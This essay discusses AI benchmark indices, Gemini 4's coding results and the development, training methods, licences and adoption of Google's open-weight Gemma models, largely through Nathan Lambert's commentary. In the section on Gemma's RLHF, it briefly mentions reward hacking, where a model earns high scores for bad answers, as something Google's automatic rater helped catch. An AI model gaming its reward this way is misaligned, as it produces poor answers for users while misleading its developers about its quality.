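FrontierCode is one of nine tests in version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines them into one score. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Lambert calls the index the most prominent independent measure of the leading models. He responded to the new version in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) the day after it came out, on 28 October 2026.

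Lambert argues that testers need a single number because people want to compare models and quote the result, but every way of combining scores distorts something. The index also has to reflect how people use models now without going out of date within three months. He thought the new ranking looked reasonable overall but found it odd that GPT-6.1 Terra beat Claude Fable 5.1. Some tests reward a model that can handle vague, open-ended work, while others reward the skills needed for repetitive tasks, and a single score hides the difference. He wants the field to phase out such indices eventually, though he expects that to take a long time.

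Google's results illustrate the problem. At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the index. Four weeks later, on version 5, which used different tests, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57.

Small leads are fragile for the same reason. FrontierCode makes up 15 per cent of the index, so 7 more points on that test add about one point to the total. HLE-Diamond makes up 10 per cent, so the same gain takes 10 more points. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply to every use.

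Lambert added that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped caring much about these indices months or even years earlier, and were concentrating instead on internal uses, such as automating AI research, and on customers who spend billions of dollars. If he is right, first place on the index benefits a company less than it appears to.

### Gemini 4

Google took first place that same day. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59 points on the index, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 had scored the day before, although only selected users could try Carbon. On a separate index for coding agents, Carbon with Antigravity scored 59, while Opus 5.5 with Claude Code scored 62. The firm noted that Google had historically done badly in this area.

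Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put it third on the main index with 61 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and one point ahead of Carbon. Neon's average task cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes, compared with $7.76 and 36 minutes for Carbon at its standard price. Neon generated about 15 per cent more tokens per task than Carbon, but each token was cheaper and came out faster.

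The coding results bear most directly on Lambert's complaint:

| Model and harness | Coding agent score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, Antigravity | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

These scores are not comparable with October's. Carbon and Opus 5.5 each scored four points lower in November than three weeks before. Neon's one-point lead in November means little, but the model did about as well as Opus 5.5 for 54 per cent of the cost. On this evidence, Lambert's May 2026 statement that Gemini had no meaningful competitor to Claude Code was out of date by November.

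Lambert was slow to cover Gemini 4. None of the twelve posts that Interconnects published between 21 September and 14 November has Gemini 4 in its title, and most are about open models or cybersecurity. On 2 December, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand spent about five minutes of *Podcast #21* on a chapter called "Gemini 4 Neon review (TRY IT!!!)". The chapter title is far more enthusiastic than "false king".

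Users complained more about Antigravity than about Neon. *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu, collected accounts of frozen tasks, unavailable models and simple edits that looped for hours. Neon can take in a million tokens, but Antigravity may lose the beginning of a session after about 128,000. In one code-review test, Antigravity raised fewer false alarms (5.2 per cent) than Claude Code or Codex, but it also found fewer of the real faults (a weighted detection rate of 70.7 per cent). Complaints on social media come from the most annoyed users, so they cannot show how common these problems are. They do resemble Lambert's experience in March 2025, when he disliked using a model that was very good.

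Kilpatrick expects models to take over most of the harness's work within about a year. A better model might well stop repeating itself over a simple edit. It would not resolve another complaint, that Google sets both a five-hour and a weekly usage limit on Antigravity and users cannot predict how much of either a complex task will use.

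## The open-weight Gemma models, 2024 to 2026

Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024, six days after it announced Gemini 1.5. They came in two sizes, 2B and 7B, each as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions. Lambert wrote the next day that the 7B model was great and fairly consistently beat Mistral 7B, a popular model from the French company Mistral. In Google's technical report, *Gemma* (2024), the 7B model averaged 56.9 over 18 tests to Mistral 7B's 54.5, but more than half of the difference came from two mathematics tests.

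Lambert also pointed out that the "7B" model has well over 8 billion parameters. Google lists 7.75 billion, plus 0.79 billion for the embedding table, for a total of 8.54 billion. The table holds 3,072 numbers for each of the 256,128 tokens in the model's vocabulary. It is so large because Google reused the vocabulary of Gemini, which handles many languages, even though this model was trained mainly on English. Lambert thought Google wanted the model to be compared with other 7B models, a size that almost anyone can run.

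He argued that people should compare models by training tokens as well as by parameters. Google trained the 7B model on 6 trillion tokens, three times as many as Meta used for Llama 2, so it ought to be better. (For the 2B model Lambert gives 2 trillion tokens, but Google's revised report of April 2024 gives 3 trillion.)

### REINFORCE

What interested Lambert most was how Google did RLHF. He had heard rumours that it used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, instead of the more complicated PPO that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and he took the Gemma report as confirmation. In REINFORCE, the model writes an answer y to a request x, and the training program then changes the weights by an amount proportional to

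(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to raise it. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for answers to the same request. If four answers earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the baseline is 2, so the first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the other two have no effect.

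The reward includes a penalty for drifting:

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the instruction-tuned model before RLHF began, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If the model has become four times as likely as π₀ to give some answer, and β is 0.1, the answer loses 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points.

REINFORCE is noisy because each update depends on the few answers the model wrote. PPO was designed to keep such updates from being too large, which matters when a robot learns a task from scratch. In RLHF the model can already write well and needs only gentle changes, so Lambert thought a simpler method made sense. Google could also reduce the noise by averaging over very large batches of answers, but he was less sure that smaller organizations could.

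Lambert's account of the penalty is a little off. Google's penalty kept Gemma near the instruction-tuned model, which was the starting point for RLHF. Lambert listed two familiar kinds of penalty, one that limits each training step and one that keeps the model near its starting point, but he presented Google's as another kind, which keeps the model near "a gold set of human annotations". Google also mixed synthetic examples with the human ones it used for instruction tuning.

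He also wrote that Google used a larger reward model. The revised report supports only the weaker claim that Google used a "high capacity model" as an automatic rater. The rater compared Gemma's answers with those of other models, which helped Google choose training settings and catch reward hacking, where a model earns high scores for bad answers. The revision no longer names REINFORCE and describes the method only as "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

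### Knowledge distillation

Gemma 2 followed in June 2024, in 2B, 9B and 27B sizes, and Gemma 3 in March 2025. Google trained both generations with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Interconnects credits Google with taking the technique much further than other labs had.

Suppose a training text reads "She poured a cup of coffee" and the student has to predict the last word. To keep things simple, only three tokens are possible:

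| Next token | Student's probability | Target in ordinary pretraining | Target in knowledge distillation | Target if the teacher writes "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| paint | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −Σ p log q, where p is the target and q the student's probability. The push on each token's score is p − q. In ordinary pretraining, "coffee" gets a push of +0.60 and "tea" gets −0.40, even though "tea" is also a good answer. With knowledge distillation, "tea" gets +0.20, "coffee" −0.05 and "paint" −0.15. The student learns from this one sentence that tea and coffee both fit and that paint hardly does.

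"Distillation" usually means training a model on answers that a stronger model has written, as in the last column. The student gets only the word the teacher happened to produce, so it would need many examples to learn that tea is somewhat likelier than coffee. But anyone who can read a model's answers can use this method, whereas knowledge distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which its owner often keeps private.

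Real vocabularies have far too many tokens to store a probability for each one. For Gemma 3, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google sampled 256 of about 262,000 tokens at each position, favouring those to which the teacher assigned higher probabilities. It set the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescaled those of the 256 to add up to one.

### Gemma 3: good at maths, poor at facts

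Gemma 3's largest model has 27 billion parameters, like Gemma 2's, which makes the two easy to compare:

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 46.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 34.3 | 42.4 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 24.9 |

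Lambert was amazed that such a small model could match Gemini 1.5 Pro at mathematics. He concluded that small models can be excellent at narrow tasks but lack depth and knowledge of the world. The comparison with Gemma 2 supports this conclusion. In nine months, Google raised the model's MATH score by 33 points and its SimpleQA score by less than one point without making the model bigger, which suggests that facts take up more room in the weights than mathematical skill does. Distillation may also have contributed to the imbalance. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar one, though from distillation at a later stage of training.

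Many readers distrusted MATH scores, so Lambert found the Chatbot Arena result more striking. Gemma 3 27B ranked ninth overall with 1338 points, based on preliminary votes, and was in the top 15 in every category. It scored 20 points above DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, so it should win about 53 of every 100 head-to-head comparisons between the two. It did worse in mathematics and coding than overall, which Lambert read as a sign that some of its appeal was superficial. The general doubts about Arena rankings also apply here.

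Gemma 3 pulled far ahead of Lambert's OLMo 2 32B only in post-training, and Google's report offers a possible reason. At that stage, Google distilled from a large instruction-tuned teacher, then used reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward, including automatic checks on mathematical answers. Ai2 also used such checks, and Google cites Lambert's earlier work on them, but Ai2 had no model of Gemini's class to use as a teacher.

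### Licences

Anyone who used Gemma 1, 2 or 3 had to accept Google's terms. Lambert reviewed the first version of those terms in February 2024. Google claimed no rights over what people generated, but it banned sexually explicit content, including sexual chatbots, with an exception for scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. It also reserved the right to update Gemma and required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version".

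The update clause came from the Responsible AI License, which the BigScience research project had developed. Lambert found it weird, and noted that StarCoder, an open coding model, had dropped the clause after complaints. The clause is awkward for businesses because a company that has tested one version of Gemma and fine-tuned it on its own data would have to redo much of that work for the next version.

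In 2024 Lambert did not think Gemma's licence terms mattered much, and he expected most researchers and product builders to comply easily. By March 2025 he was saying that licences like Gemma's slowed adoption, because of the legal risk and the conditions they put on any model made from Gemma. Most teams could not yet show that an open model would earn them money, so they had little argument to make when their lawyers recommended something safer.

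Meta's Llama also had a restrictive licence, yet it was the most downloaded open family until September 2025. So a restrictive licence did not stop people from using a model when they had few alternatives. It probably drives away more users now that companies can get a good Chinese model under Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google moved to Apache 2.0 in April 2026 with Gemma 4, which Lambert expected to "massively boost adoption".

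### Gemma 4

Gemma 4 had four sizes at launch. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the details:

| Model | Total parameters | Note |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5B | 2.3B "effective" |
| E4B | 8B | 4.5B "effective" |
| 26B-A4B | 26B | Mixture of experts, 3.8B used for each token |
| 31B | 31B | Uses all its parameters for every token |

The "effective" parameter counts leave out extra embedding tables, which the model uses for lookups instead of calculations. By July, Google had added a 12B model that takes in sound and images directly, without the separate encoders that most such models need. The largest model in the July report is still the 31B, although in April Lambert had mentioned rumours of one with over 100 billion parameters.

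Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and it scores far higher than Gemma 3. The 31B model scored 89.2 per cent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.8 for Gemma 3 27B. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 19.5 per cent without search, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Google took about 13 months to reach that score with an open-weight model.

Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026) lists five things that Lambert would check before investing in an open model:

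1. How well does it perform for its size? He thought the 31B model rivalled Qwen 3.5 27B, the leader in that class, from the Chinese company Alibaba.
2. Which country does it come from? Some businesses will not use Chinese models.
3. Does the licence need a lawyer's approval? This slows mid-sized and large companies.
4. Does popular software run it properly at release? Researchers needed about six weeks to get Qwen 3.5 working well in their tools.
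5. How easily can people fine-tune it? Lambert knew of nobody who measured this systematically.

A buyer can answer the first three questions on launch day, and Gemma 4 did well on all of them. Earlier Gemma models had trouble with the other two. For instance, the first Gemma model's unusual design was incompatible with a common way of speeding up attention on consumer graphics cards, though an outside developer fixed this the same day.

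Lambert predicted that ease of use would entirely determine Gemma 4's success, and that a swing of 5 to 10 per cent on benchmarks would not matter at all. He was cautiously optimistic, partly because the 31B model is small enough for researchers to work with and good enough for companies to use. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *The latest open artifacts (#8)*, had already noted that models of around 30 billion parameters were popular with developers.

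His follow-up in Interconnects in May 2026 was encouraging but does not really test the prediction. Gemma 4 models tied with or beat Qwen models of the same size, and he had heard few complaints, though he admitted that this could be because researchers had not yet made Gemma their default. He also wrote that an American model with good enough benchmarks and a permissive licence would be widely adopted. This theory differs from his April one because it leaves out ease of use, but both will look right if Gemma 4 does well.

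### Counting downloads

Lambert collects his own data on adoption, so he has better evidence than most commentators. He launched the ATOM Project just as Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads. He argues that researchers and companies build on whichever open models are best, and that America should not leave those models to China. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 models in *The ATOM Report*, mostly through Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

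Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total and 69 per cent of the new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions) uploaded in February 2026. Gemma and Llama each held about 10 per cent over the preceding year, still much more than any other family except Qwen.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for every automated test adds thousands of downloads. A company that copies a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. This may be why Gemma 3's 1B and 12B models were among the ten most downloaded in their size classes in May 2026, while the much-praised 27B was not.

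Lambert and Brand therefore also calculate a relative adoption metric. They divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Qwen 3.5 4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days and the tenth-ranked model had 500,000, so Qwen scored 4.8. Two American models scored much higher. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B still scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 11.0 after 60.

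The download totals in *The ATOM Report* stop just before Gemma 4. In August 2026, Google announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) that Gemma had passed a billion downloads and that developers had published over 100,000 variants. Fortune (2026) cited Hugging Face figures of 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, along with Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives.

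Google's count of a billion downloads is hard to reconcile with Lambert's data. Subtracting Llama, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Olmo and IBM's models from his American total leaves only about 110 million downloads by March for Google, Microsoft and everyone else. Gemma 4 may have been very popular, but Google is probably also counting other download sites and specialised versions of Gemma that Lambert leaves out. Google clearly passed Meta in 2026, but these totals can't show how much of that is due to Gemma 4 and how much to the new licence.

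### American open models at the end of 2026

| Family | Licence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Custom, restrictive | 476 million downloads by March 2026, but little growth after Llama 4 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | Permissive | 79 million downloads by March 2026 |
| Gemma (Google) | Apache 2.0 since Gemma 4 | About 10 per cent of new derivatives |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Permissive | 31 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026 |
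| Olmo (Ai2) | Fully open | 15 million downloads over the same months |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | Permissive | Top American open model in November 2026 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Revenue share, with a usage policy | Top American open model since 1 December 2026 |

Gemma is one of the most widely used open-weight model families, but it no longer competes to be the most capable. In June 2026 Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Arena with 1451 points, 24 points behind the best open model, the Chinese GLM 5.1, which has 744 billion parameters. Gemma 4 is very good for its size. But Ergo has about a trillion parameters, and Google has released no open-weight model of comparable size.

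In the podcast of 2 December, Lambert estimated that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models. He finds the latest OpenAI or Anthropic model that the open model beats on a combined index, then counts the months since that closed model's release. For Ergo this was GPT-5.5. Lambert was using GPT-5.5 in May, so six months slightly understates the lag. American open models had previously been eight or nine months behind, and Chinese ones four to six. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of the best open models since January 2026 at four months, which fits his range for Chinese models.

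Lambert said he might look back on Ergo as the moment when American open models changed course. He had been more pessimistic two weeks earlier, when Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and Lambert expected much of the company's funding for open models to end. He also worries that a single cyberattack using a Chinese open model could lead the US government to cut off access to such models, leaving many American companies in need of a replacement.

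Ergo also brings back the licensing problem that Google had just solved for Gemma. In the December podcast, Brand said that developers had switched to open licences after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was released under one in January 2025, and that many were now switching to licences with revenue conditions, which he called "two steps backwards". He doubted that Amazon would earn enough from Ergo to justify the legal work for itself and its customers. Lambert thought Amazon mainly wanted to serve companies that already use its cloud, for whom one more Amazon contract may not matter much. Nvidia and Thinking Machines have kept to permissive licences. Lambert wants to know whether revenue sharing makes money for the firms that have tried it.
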